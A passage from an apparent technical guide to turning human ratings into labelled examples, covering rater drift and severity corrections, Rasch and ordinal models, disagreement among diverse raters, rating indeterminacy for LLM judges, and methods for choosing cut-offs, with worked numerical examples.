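A rater's habits can also change during a project, which psychometricians call drift. Raters may become stricter as they learn to spot errors, or more lenient as they tire. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring raters' severity for this reason. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common statistical models of raters don't account for drift or for the influence of items rated earlier.

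A change in a rater's average isn't enough to show drift. If Ben's average rises from 3.2 in the first week to 3.8 in the third, Ben may have become more lenient, or the responses may have improved. To find out which, we need Ben to score something whose quality hasn't changed.

### Training and monitoring raters

Worked examples show raters how the instructions apply to real cases. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) asked professional translators how closely a translation matched the meaning of the original, and illustrated every score with pairs of sentences. The pair "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" gets a 2 out of 5, because the sentences share most of their words but not their meaning.

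In a trial with six languages, Fleiss' kappa for these instructions averaged 0.43 for translations into English and 0.67 for translations out of English. An older, more general quality scale averaged 0.34 and 0.52. But agreement was lower with the new instructions in five of the twelve combinations of language and direction. The new scale also had four points instead of five, and its instructions told raters to consider only meaning. Either of these changes could have raised agreement, so the trial doesn't show how much the examples helped.

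A practice round shows whether raters have understood the examples. Each rater scores a small batch of responses for which experienced raters have already agreed on scores and reasons, then sees where their own scores differ. Feedback should name the rule that the rater missed, because a rater who is told only that their scores are too low might add a point to everything. A second round needs new responses, because raters may remember the answers from the first.

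During the main collection, a developer can mix unmarked calibration items in with the other responses. If Ben's average rises from 3.0 to 3.6 between comparable sets of calibration items with the same agreed scores, he has probably become more lenient by about 0.6 of a point. Calibration items can also reveal drift by the whole panel that comparisons between raters would miss, because raters who all drift in the same direction continue to agree.

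Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the 2.5% of raters at each extreme of severity and of centrality to decide who needs more training. In a large panel, this rule always flags someone, even if the differences between raters are trivial. A fixed limit, such as an average difference of half a point from the agreed scores, avoids this.

Training doesn't remove every difference between raters. OpenAI's 15 summary raters had training and specific rules, such as giving at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy to a summary containing any statement not in the article. Yet for summaries with at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from only 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to the large share of high scores, but they also found that some raters were consistently more severe than others. The translators in the study by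 Licht and colleagues had at least three years' experience and had passed a training process, but they still applied the scale very differently.

Large educational testing companies seem to do better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in their pools of highly trained raters. But many of those raters score tests as a long-term career, so experience and selection may matter as much as training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the raters and have both halves score the same new responses. Testing both groups again some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

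### Subtracting a rater's average

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average from their scores, which assumes that all raters received equally good responses. Suppose that Ben scores only R1, R2 and R3, while Ann scores only R4, R5 and R6, so the severe rater gets the three best responses. The last column of the table uses extra ratings, explained below.

| Response | Rater | Score | Minus rater's average | z-score | Corrected using shared responses |
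|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ben | 5 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 5.00 |
| R2 | Ben | 4 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 4.00 |
| R3 | Ben | 4 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 3.75 |
| R4 | Ann | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| R5 | Ann | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| R6 | Ann | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.50 |

R4 ranks first on the raw scores, although all three raters together placed it fourth. Subtracting each rater's average still leaves R4 first, because it removes differences in quality along with differences in severity. Ben's average of 4.33 is low because he is severe, but the good responses he rated have raised it. Ann's average of 5 is high because she is lenient, but the weaker responses she rated have lowered it.

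A z-score also corrects for how widely a rater spreads their scores. With m for the rater's average and s for the standard deviation of their scores,

z = (score − m) / s.

In the example, z-scores rank R1 first only because Ben's three scores are close together, and z-scoring magnifies the differences between them. R4 and R5 still rank above R2 and R3.

The organizers of the annual machine translation evaluation have converted each rater's scores, which range from 0 to 100, to z-scores, averaged them for each translated segment, and then averaged the segments for each system (Zhang and Toral, 2019, *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*). *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that the 2019 evaluation typically had 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system after the organizers used quality-control items to filter out bad ratings.

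With so many ratings, the correction makes little difference to the ranking of systems. In Zhang and Toral's results for Chinese to English in 2017, one of the top two systems led by 73.8 to 73.2 on raw scores, and the other led by 0.209 to 0.208 on z-scores. In 2017 and 2018, every system that changed places in this language pair stayed within a group whose differences were not statistically significant. Rater severity largely averages out when many raters score each system, but it matters much more for the label of a single response, which depends on only a few raters.

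Z-scores are reasonable when raters receive large random samples from the same set of responses. Knowles (2021) warns in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that changes to WMT's rating procedures have moved the evaluation away from some of its original statistical assumptions, which calls its rankings into question.

Even with random samples, z-scores lose the absolute meaning of the scale. A z-score of 0 means that a response was average for its rater, not that it was acceptable. If every response improved by one point, the z-scores would stay the same, and a cut-off based on them would reject as many responses as before.

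### Using responses that raters share

Now suppose Ann and Ben both score R3 and R4. Ann's score is 2 points higher than Ben's on R3 and 3 points higher on R4, so her average offset is 2.5 points. The last column of the table shows the scores after subtracting 2.5 from all of Ann's scores and averaging the two raters' scores for R3 and R4. The order is now R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R6, which matches the full panel's order except that R2 and R3 tie in the panel's averages.

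Two shared responses are still very few. If Ann and Ben had shared only R3, the offset would have been 2 points, and R4 would have tied with R2 and R3.

The shared responses show how far apart the two raters are, but not which of them is right. The table puts all the scores on Ben's scale, where a cut-off of 5 accepts only R1. Adding 2.5 to Ben's scores instead would put them all on Ann's scale, where the same cut-off accepts five responses. Moving each rater's scores halfway towards the other's gives 6.25, 5.25, 5.00, 4.50, 3.75 and 2.75, and the cut-off accepts three. All three versions rank the responses identically, so a developer who wants to use a cut-off also has to decide which standard to apply.

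Calibration items with agreed scores provide that standard. Licht and colleagues wanted to compare translation systems for 14 languages, each rated by different people. They made a set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each pair consisting of a machine translation and a human translation of the same text, and chose pairs on which raters in earlier evaluations had agreed. Every rater scored this set as well as translations in their own language. If a rater gave the set an average of 3.2 and the agreed average was 3.0, the correction would subtract 0.2 from all that rater's scores.

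The study applied the correction to each language, not each rater. For every item, the researchers took the median of the raters' scores, and then averaged these medians over the calibration set. The shift for a language was

α = agreed average − the language's average on the calibration set.

They also tried a correction that stretches the scale as well as shifting it,

adjusted score = β × score + α.

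This requires a second fixed point. The researchers used professional human translations, which they assumed to be equally good in every language and set to the overall average of 4.687. If C is a language's average on the calibration set and H its average for human translations, the adjusted values have to be 3.0 and 4.687 in the example, so

β = (4.687 − 3.0) / (H − C).

A language with C = 3.2 and H = 4.2 would have a β of 1.69 and an α of −2.40. A score of 4 would become 4.35, but a score of 2 would become 0.98, below the scale's minimum of 1. This also happened in the real data, where translation from Georgian scored 1.04 before the combined correction and 0.90 after it.

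The shift alone worked better than the shift and stretch together. Across both directions of translation, the correlation with BLEU, an automatic score that measures overlap with a human translation, was 0.797 for the raw scores, 0.854 after the shift and 0.839 after the shift and stretch. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is a weak standard, and there was no true score to compare with. The stretch may have lowered the correlation because human translations weren't equally good in every language.

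After the correction, the score for translation from Bulgarian rose from 3.70 to 4.19, while the score for translation from Hindi fell from 4.94 to 4.64. If a developer released only systems that scored at least 4, the Bulgarian system would pass only with the correction. The method assumes that raters are as strict when they compare two English sentences as when they compare a translation with a foreign original.

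### How many calibration items a rater needs

Correcting for a rater's severity can make scores less accurate if the correction is based on too few items. Broukhim and colleagues collected text ratings on a slider from 1 to 100, which had a variance of 163.5 between raters and a residual variance of 356.8. If a rater scores n calibration items whose agreed scores are accurate, the error in the rater's estimated severity has a variance of 356.8/n. With two items this is 178.4, so subtracting the estimate would add more error than it removed. With 25 items it is 14.3, and the correction would remove about 91% of the variance caused by severity.

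This may be one reason why John Langford, programme chair of the 2012 ICML machine learning conference, found that correcting reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote this remark and list small samples among the problems with such corrections.

A safer method applies only part of the estimated shift, multiplying it by

variance between raters / (variance between raters + leftover variance / n).

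With the figures above, a developer would subtract 48% of a shift estimated from two items and 92% of a shift estimated from 25 items. This method, called shrinkage, moves uncertain estimates towards the panel's average, so a rater who happened to dislike two calibration items doesn't get a large correction.

### Estimating severity and quality together

A developer can have different groups of raters share different responses, then estimate all the shifts and response qualities at once, instead of giving everyone the same calibration items. Ann's and Ben's scores can be compared even if they rated no responses in common, as long as each shares some with Cy. But comparisons through long chains of raters are less accurate, because an error in one link affects every comparison that depends on it.

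A dataset can have several ratings per response and still lack this overlap. Suppose three raters score every response in one batch and three others score every response in another. If the first batch has higher scores, nobody can tell whether its responses were better or its raters more lenient. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend overlap across raters and responses as well as three to five ratings per response.

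The additive model is the simplest to fit. When Ben scores R1 to R4 and Ann scores R3 to R6, it gives the same offset of 2.5 as before, because the difference between the raters can be estimated only from R3 and R4, which both of them scored. Its weaknesses are that it treats the steps between scores as equal and can predict scores outside the scale.

The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

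log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here P(k) is the probability of score k, θ the response's quality, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, ρ the rater's severity and τₖ the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. If there is only one criterion, δ drops out. Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5, and the severities are −1 for Ann and 1 for Ben. For Ann, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, so Ann is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. For Ben, it is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so Ben is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5.

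The resulting qualities are on their own scale, so a developer has to convert them back to the rating scale before applying a cut-off. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, does this with a "fair average", the score that a rater of average severity would be expected to give. It is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability for such a rater. On a scale from 1 to 3 with step difficulties of −1 and 1, a response with a quality of 0.5 has a fair average of 2.21. A rater one unit more severe would give it 1.79 on average, and a rater one unit more lenient would give it 2.57. Like the additive model, this method defines the standard by the raters who took part, so if the panel as a whole is too lenient, the fair averages will be too high.

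Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model in which each rater has their own step difficulties. This captures centrality, since a rater with widely spaced steps gives the middle scores to a wide range of responses. However, this version has many more numbers to estimate, and if a rater scored few responses, their unusual steps may be noise.

An ordinal mixed model is similar but usually works with the probability of reaching each score or higher:

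log(P(score ≥ k) / P(score < k)) = θ − ρ − τₖ.

It treats raters' severities as draws from a common distribution, which produces the shrinkage described above. It therefore suits crowdsourced data, where many raters score only a few responses each.

Applying the Rasch model to OpenAI's summaries changed which systems ranked highest. T5's summaries had the highest raw average of any language model's. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look better than they were.

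That explanation should be treated cautiously. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so every system should have had a similar mix of severe and lenient raters, and severity should largely have cancelled out of the raw averages. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate one model for all the systems. Each fit needs its own zero point, and some of the change in order may come from how these zero points line up. The researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

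A developer should check that a model fits before using its corrected scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fitted Rasch models to human and LLM ratings of summaries, measured how far the predicted ratings were from the real ones. It also checked whether the estimates were precise enough to tell the summaries apart, and whether raters had used all five points of the scale. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, so a poor fit is a reason to investigate the ratings, not to look for a more flexible model.

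### When nothing is known about the raters' scales

All these corrections assume something about how raters use the scale. Wang and Shah proved that even without such assumptions, each rater's scores contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded.

The basic case has two items and two raters, and each rater scores one item chosen at random. Each rater turns an item's true value into a score by an unknown rule, which must only ensure that the same rater would always give a better item a higher score. One rater might use only scores from 0.6 to 1 and the other only scores from 0 to 0.4, and an opponent may even choose the rules to cause mistakes. Since each rater scores only one item, there are no rankings to use, and anyone who ignores the scores has a 50% chance of picking the better item.

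Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. If two raters each score one item, and one rater's scores are always higher than the other's, this method chooses whichever item the lenient rater happened to get, and is right half the time. Wang and Shah showed that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case.

Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring item most of the time, and to do so more often when the gap between the scores is large. If the gap is d, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring item is

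(1 + w(d)) / 2, where for example w(d) = d / (1 + d).

Suppose Ann and Ben each rate one of two responses, R1 and R4, and R1 is better. If Ann rates R1 and Ben rates R4, the scores are 7 and 3, so R1 leads by 4. With a gap of 4, the method picks the higher-scored response 90% of the time, so it is right 90% of the time. If Ann rates R4 and Ben rates R1, the scores are 6 and 5, so R4 leads by 1. With a gap of 1, the method picks the higher-scored response 75% of the time, so it is right only 25% of the time. Its average success rate over the two assignments is 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

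This always works because severity has opposite effects in the two assignments. The better item's leads in the two assignments, counting a deficit as negative, add up to the gap Ann would see between the items plus the gap Ben would see. Both gaps favour the better item, so the sum is always positive. In the example it is 4 − 1 = 3, which is also Ann's gap of 1 plus Ben's gap of 2. So whenever the worse item gets the higher score in one assignment, the better item leads by a larger margin in the other, and the method relies more on larger margins.

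Wang and Shah considered two items scored by separate groups of raters, as when each visitor to a website sees only one of two designs. Simply choosing the item with the higher mean or median score can fail to beat guessing, however large the groups. Their own method, applied to pairs of scores and followed by a majority vote, always beats guessing. They also proved that a version for ranking many items does better than any method that uses only the raters' rankings, if every true order is equally likely before the scores are seen.

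In practice, the guaranteed advantage of Wang and Shah's method over guessing can be tiny, and the method needs random assignment. It also loses accuracy when raters are calibrated. In one simulation with calibrated raters, it was wrong about 38% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one rater's scores were shifted up by a full point, it was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who can collect calibration items should do that instead.

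The result also does not help in choosing a cut-off. If a rater's scale is completely unknown, a 5 could represent any level of quality, so no calculation can show whether the response is good.

### Mean, median or fitted model

The mean uses every rater's score, but one careless rater can change it. Scores of 6, 6 and 1 have a mean of 4.33 and a median of 6. The median is better if the 1 was a slip, but it hides the problem if that rater noticed a serious error that the others missed.

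The median can also discard useful information. Cy's score is the middle one for all six responses in the original table, so the medians are the same as Cy's scores. R5 and R6 tie at 3, although Ann and Ben both scored R5 higher than R6. With a cut-off of 6, R1 and R3 pass on the median, but only R1 passes on the mean.

Neither the mean nor the median corrects for a missing rater. If Ben hadn't scored R2, its mean and median would both be 6, compared with the full panel's mean of 5.33. Subtracting each remaining rater's shift (+1.33 for Ann, 0 for Cy) gives scores of 5.67 and 5, which average 5.33 again. A fitted ordinal model makes the same kind of adjustment without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal.

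The mean is adequate when the same raters score everything and a few scoring errors don't matter. The median suits panels of five or more in which some raters are unreliable. A fitted model is worth the extra work when different raters score different responses and their assignments overlap enough to estimate each rater's severity.

### When disagreement is a real difference of view

Correcting for severity assumes that raters agree about the responses and differ only in the numbers they use. But a rater may give low scores because they consider most of the responses harmful, and subtracting that rater's shift would then remove a real difference of opinion from the data.

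*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examines how people from different demographic groups score harm. In one dataset, raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). For each group, the researchers tested whether each higher score meant the image was more likely to have an unsafe reference label, and measured how well the group's scores separated safe from unsafe images overall.

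Which groups did worst depended on the reference. When it came from experts following written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the step-by-step measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When it came from the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's judgment did. A developer who removed the "least responsive" raters would therefore have removed different people depending on the reference.

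The researchers criticize models that place all raters on a single scale of harm, because real differences in perception then show up as poor fit or residual error. They warn against using their own measures to exclude groups, and recommend talking to raters to find out why scores differ.

Some differences between groups do reflect missing knowledge. In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, the scores of raters aged 18 to 24 tracked the rest of the crowd's judgments most closely. The dataset's creators had noted that younger people may know the slang in the comments better. Failing to recognize an insult is a gap in knowledge, not a difference of opinion about whether the insult is harmful.

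Asking raters to score some responses again helps distinguish slips from opinions, because raters usually don't repeat a slip. They do repeat scores based on a misunderstanding of the instructions, so the developer should also ask for their reasons. If raters disagree because they have distinct points of view, *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* offers an alternative to a single score. Its model groups raters whose judgments of racism follow similar patterns and gives each text a separate score for each group.

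### Responses with more than one defensible rating

Even a single rater may think that two different ratings of the same item are reasonable. A joke could be toxic if the speaker is mocking a group and harmless if the speaker belongs to it, and the rater may not know which is true. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such raters have to choose one answer.

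Suppose that half the raters call a response toxic and half don't. They may hold firm and opposite opinions, or they may all think that both answers are defensible and choose at random. A developer who wants to block anything that most people could reasonably consider toxic should block the response only in the second case, but the ratings are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless raters are told what to do when several answers seem right.

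This can change which LLM judge looks best. In a toxicity task with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared the models with people's forced choices. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse at matching people's decisions. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new one.

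The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted another answer. They tried a range of assumptions based on the LLM judges' behaviour. The results therefore show that the problem can be serious, but not how often it occurs with real raters.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, or letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can be helped by collecting both kinds of answer for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 such items were almost as useful as complete data. On a 1-to-7 scale, a rater could similarly mark a response as "4 or 5".

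### What averaging and dropping disputed responses lose

If three raters give a response a 6 and three give it a 2, the average is 4, the same as if all six had found it mediocre. The average also depends on which raters the developer hired. If four of the six would give the response a 6 and two would give it a 2, the average is 4.67, but if only two would give it a 6 and four would give it a 2, the average is 3.33. With a cut-off of 4, the same response is labelled positive with the first panel and negative with the second.

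Dropping disputed responses, as HelpSteer2 did, avoids labels that half the panel would reject. But it can also remove the cases on which people's values differ, which makes a judge that handles them badly look more accurate. Suppose that an LLM judge matches the majority on 95% of undisputed responses and 60% of disputed ones, and that 10% of responses are disputed. Its accuracy is 91.5% on all responses, but 95% if the developer drops the disputed ones. If the developer instead keeps every rating, along with a code for the rater who gave it, they can report accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed responses, so that readers can see the judge's weakness on the disputed ones.

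## Choosing the cut-off between positive and negative examples

After correcting and combining the raters' scores, the developer chooses the cut-off. Some rules for choosing it are based on the scale or the scores alone, while others are based on people's judgment of what is good enough or on how serious different mistakes would be.

### Cut-offs taken from the scale or the scores

The simplest rule uses the midpoint of the scale. In the table, the midpoint is 4, and four of the six responses have a higher average rating. A developer can set this cut-off before collecting ratings, so nobody can later pick the value that makes a favoured model look best. But the rule makes sense only if raters treat the midpoint as the border between good and bad, and Ann and Ben used it very differently.

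Another common rule sets the cut-off at the average of all the scores, which is 4.5 in the table and makes R1, R2 and R3 positive. A similar rule uses the median, which splits the responses in half, apart from ties. With either rule, a response's label depends on the other responses in the set. If the developer added four responses that each averaged 7, the overall average would rise to 5.5, and R2 and R3 would become negative even though their ratings had not changed.

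A developer can also take the top quarter of responses as positive and the bottom quarter as negative, and discard the rest. This gives equal numbers of each and a wide gap between them, which is useful for testing whether an LLM judge can tell strong responses from weak ones. This test doesn't show whether the judge can recognize an acceptable response, because the top quarter of a poor set may still be poor. Ties are also a problem, since anyone who wanted the top two of the six responses would have to choose between R2 and R3, which both average 5.33.

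### Film ratings

Researchers who build recommendation systems often convert star ratings into positive and negative examples. Gupta, Raghuprasad and Kumar (2018), in *A Hybrid Variational Autoencoder for Collaborative Filtering*, used 20 million film ratings from the website MovieLens and counted a film as positive if the user had rated it above 3.5, a cut-off they chose to match an earlier paper. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation*, counted 4s and 5s as positive in two sets of Amazon product ratings because they considered these a sure sign that the customer liked the product.

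For single ratings, the cut-offs "above 3.5" and "4 or more" give the same labels. MovieLens users rated films in half-star steps and Amazon customers in whole stars, so no rating falls between 3.5 and 4. The two cut-offs can give different labels when a developer averages several raters' scores. A response with ratings of 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.67, which is positive under the first cut-off and negative under the second.

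A lower cut-off is just as easy to defend. In *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs*, Dirks and Poole (2020) mention "3 stars or more" as a possible guess at when viewers are happy with a film, but say that the right value is unknown. A 3-star film would be positive under that guess and negative under the other two rules.

Using the same cut-off as an earlier paper, as Gupta and colleagues did, makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that viewers start to like films at that rating. The negative class in both recommendation studies also includes everything that a user hadn't rated. A film that someone found decent and gave 3.5 stars therefore has the same label as one they have never heard of.

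### The AVA photographs

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) is a collection of about 255,000 photographs that researchers use to train and test models of how attractive a picture is. The photographs come from nearly 900 themed contests on DPChallenge, a website for amateur photographers, where people scored them from 1 to 10. *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) reports an average of about 200 ratings per photograph. The photographs' average scores cluster around 5.5, but the ratings of a single photograph vary much more, with a typical standard deviation of 1.43.

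Researchers usually count a photograph as good if its average score on a scale from 1 to 10 is above 5. This cut-off is below the scale's midpoint of 5.5 and differs from the collection's average. Ghosal and Smolic (2022), in *Image Aesthetics Assessment Using Graph Attention Network*, call the cut-off "quite arbitrary" and note that results are sensitive to small changes in it. They put the ratio of good to bad photographs at 7 to 3, whereas a cut-off near 5.5 would have produced classes of roughly equal size.

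With this ratio, a model that called every photograph good would be right 70% of the time. Ghosal and Smolic give the example of a model that recognizes every good photograph and guesses at random on the bad ones. Its accuracy would be

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%,

which is higher than that of any published model in their comparison. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good photographs and the accuracy on bad ones, which would be 75% for this model. The difference is large for some real models too. One had an accuracy of 75.4% and a balanced accuracy of only 62.8%.

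Some researchers leave out photographs close to the cut-off. In *Deep Aesthetic Quality Assessment with Semantic Information*, Kao, He and Huang (2016) trained models with and without the photographs whose average rating was between 4 and 6. Leaving these out reduced the training set from 165,751 photographs to 38,994. In both cases they tested the models on the same 20,000 photographs, without removing any near the cut-off. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, in percent.

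| Model | Trained on all photographs | Trained without those from 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only to judge attractiveness | 72.19 | 75.13 |
| Network that also learns to recognize the subject | 76.15 | 75.90 |
| Larger network, first trained on other images | 79.08 | 77.71 |

The band removed 76% of the training data, yet the simplest network improved and the other two got only slightly worse. Photographs far from the cut-off were therefore much more useful per example. The researchers didn't also train on 38,994 photographs drawn at random from the full set, so the result doesn't separate the effect of clearer examples from the effect of fewer examples.

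The band probably also made the classes less equal in size. It extends only half a point above the overall average of 5.5 but one and a half points below it. Fewer photographs lie that far from the average, so the band would remove a larger share of the bad photographs than of the good ones.

Kao and colleagues also used a cut-off of 5 for Photo.net, a collection whose users score photographs from 1 to 7, this time because earlier researchers had taken 5 as the median rating. A 5 is relatively higher on Photo.net's scale than on AVA's. If both scales ran from 0 to 100, the cut-off would be 67 for Photo.net and 44 for AVA.

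### Asking people what is good enough

A cut-off has a clear meaning if it matches a described point on the scale, as "4 or more" does on the earlier helpfulness scale, where a 4 means usable as it is. But the description applies to each rater's score, not to the average. A response with scores of 5, 3 and 3 averages 3.67, and one with scores of 4, 4 and 2 averages 3.33. A cut-off of 3.5 on the average accepts the first, which only one rater considered usable, and rejects the second, which two did. It's better to require a majority of raters to give at least a 4. If a wrong positive label would do serious harm, the developer can require all raters to agree, as TRUE does for factual consistency.

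If the points on the scale have no descriptions, a developer can ask a second group of raters a yes-or-no question about a sample of the responses, such as "Could the user use this as it is?" These raters shouldn't see the scores. Suppose 25% of responses with an average score near 4 get a yes, 40% of those near 4.5, 60% of those near 5 and 80% of those near 5.5. The share reaches one half at about 4.75, which becomes the cut-off for the responses outside the sample. Exam designers use a similar procedure called the contrasting-groups method. Teachers say which students are competent, and the designers look for the test score that best separates those students from the others.

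The yes-or-no answers also show whether any cut-off would work. If the share of yes answers rose only from 40% to 60% between the lowest and highest scores, the ratings would be measuring something other than usability. Stricter people say yes less often, so a panel as strict as Ben would produce a higher cut-off than one as lenient as Ann.

Exam boards often have experts set the pass mark with the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. It works as follows:

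1. The experts agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly.
3. Adding up an expert's probabilities gives the score that the expert would expect from a borderline candidate. For five questions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 3.2 out of 5.
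4. The experts compare their estimates, discuss the largest differences and often look at how real candidates did. They then revise their estimates.
5. The average of the experts' final totals becomes the pass mark.

To apply the method to ratings, a developer can ask experts what score a barely acceptable response should get on each quality. In this invented example, three experts do so using a scale from 1 to 7.

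| Expert | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Third | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.25 |

The cut-off for a response's average over the four qualities is 4.75. The three experts' individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the cut-off has a standard error of 0.5/√3, or 0.29. Another panel of three could easily have arrived at 4.5 or 5.

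The example also shows a weakness of applying a single cut-off to an average. All three experts expected an accuracy score of at least 6, but a response with 3 for accuracy, 6 for completeness, 6 for clarity and 5 for tone averages 5 and passes. A separate minimum for accuracy would prevent this.

The hardest step is imagining the borderline case, because an expert who pictures a typical response instead will set the cut-off too high or too low. Showing the experts real responses near the proposed cut-off is a useful check. If they find most of the responses just above the cut-off unacceptable, they should revise their estimates.

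### Labels on the wrong side of the cut-off

Even a well-chosen cut-off produces wrong labels, because the average of a few ratings differs from the average from a very large number of raters. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s around this true score, the average of k ratings has a standard error of s/√k. With s = 1.2, the standard error is 0.69 for three raters and 0.40 for nine.

A response whose true score is 0.5 above the cut-off can still receive an average rating below it. With three raters, the standard error of the average is 0.69, so the true score is 0.5/0.69 = 0.72 standard errors above the cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed, the average falls below the cut-off 24% of the time. With nine raters, the true score is 1.25 standard errors above the cut-off, and this happens 11% of the time.

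An exclusion band of one point on each side of the cut-off lowers the risk much further. The response gets a negative label only if its average is more than a point below the cut-off, which requires an error below −1.5. With three raters, this happens 1.5% of the time. The last two columns of the table show the results for this band with three raters.

| True score above cut-off by | Negative, three raters | Negative, nine raters | Negative, with band | Positive, with band |
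|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36% | 27% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 11% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 7.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 76% |

The figure of 1.5% makes the band look better than it is, because it includes responses that the developer drops. A response 0.5 above the cut-off gets the right label only 24% of the time, and the developer drops it about 75% of the time. Among such responses that stay in the evaluation set, about 6% have the wrong label. This is still much lower than the 24% error rate without the band, but the developer has to discard three-quarters of these responses to achieve it.

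These calculations assume that raters make independent errors. If all the raters share an error, an exclusion band protects against it only if the band is wider than the error.

The band should be wider when the standard error is larger. To keep the risk of a wrong label below 5% even for responses whose true score is very close to the cut-off, the band must extend about 1.64 standard errors on each side. That is 1.14 points with three raters and 0.66 with nine. For AVA, the standard error is roughly 1.43/√200, or 0.10, so 0.17 points on each side would be enough. Noise in the average scores therefore can't justify a band of one point. A band that wide mainly removes photographs of middling quality, which may help training but makes a test easier.

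A developer can collect more ratings for responses near the cut-off instead of dropping them. For example, three raters might score every response, and six more might score only those whose first average falls within a point of the cut-off. Responses that are still close after nine ratings really are borderline, and the developer can keep them as a separate group.

### Why very high scores overstate quality

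A response with an average of 6.5 probably has a true score below 6.5. It may have scored so well partly because it is good and partly because its raters happened to be generous, and among the highest scores, generous errors are more common than harsh ones. This effect is called regression to the mean. The best estimate of the true score, if both true scores and errors follow normal distributions, is

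estimated true score = sample average + reliability × (observed score − sample average).

With a reliability of 0.74, about the value that Broukhim and colleagues found for the average of nine ratings of text, and a sample average of 4.5, the estimate for a response that scored 6.5 is

4.5 + 0.74 × (6.5 − 4.5) = 5.98.

If a developer wants positive examples with a true score of at least 6, a cut-off of 6 is too low, because a response that scores exactly 6 has an estimated true score of only 5.6. Even among responses that score 6.5, about half have a true score below 6.

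Rules that select a top percentage of responses are especially prone to this effect. If new raters scored the top 10% again, the average score would probably fall, even though the responses hadn't changed. The ratings used to select responses therefore shouldn't also be used to measure how good those responses are.

The estimate of a response's true score depends on which group the response belongs to. Suppose that poems average 3.5 and tax advice averages 5.5, and that reliability is 0.74 within each group. A response rated 6.5 then has an estimated true score of 5.7 if it is a poem and 6.2 if it is tax advice. A developer who ignores this will accept more poems that scored high by chance than tax answers that did.

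### Cut-offs derived from the costs of mistakes

Dirks and Poole set the cut-off at the point where accepting something neither gains nor loses money. Their main example is a mine deciding which rocks to process. The profit from a rock is the value of its copper minus the cost of processing it. If each percentage point of copper is worth $8.16 and processing costs $4.08, the mine breaks even on a rock with 4.08/8.16 = 0.5% copper.

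A mistake matters more the further the item is from the break-even point. If that point is 0.30% copper, wrongly accepting a rock with 0.29% costs almost nothing, while accepting one with 0.10% costs much more. Dirks and Poole apply the same idea to film recommendations, defining the benefit of recommending a film as the viewer's rating minus the cut-off. They compare models across the whole range of cut-offs instead of choosing one, and in their example, one model is better below 3.7 stars and the other is better above it.

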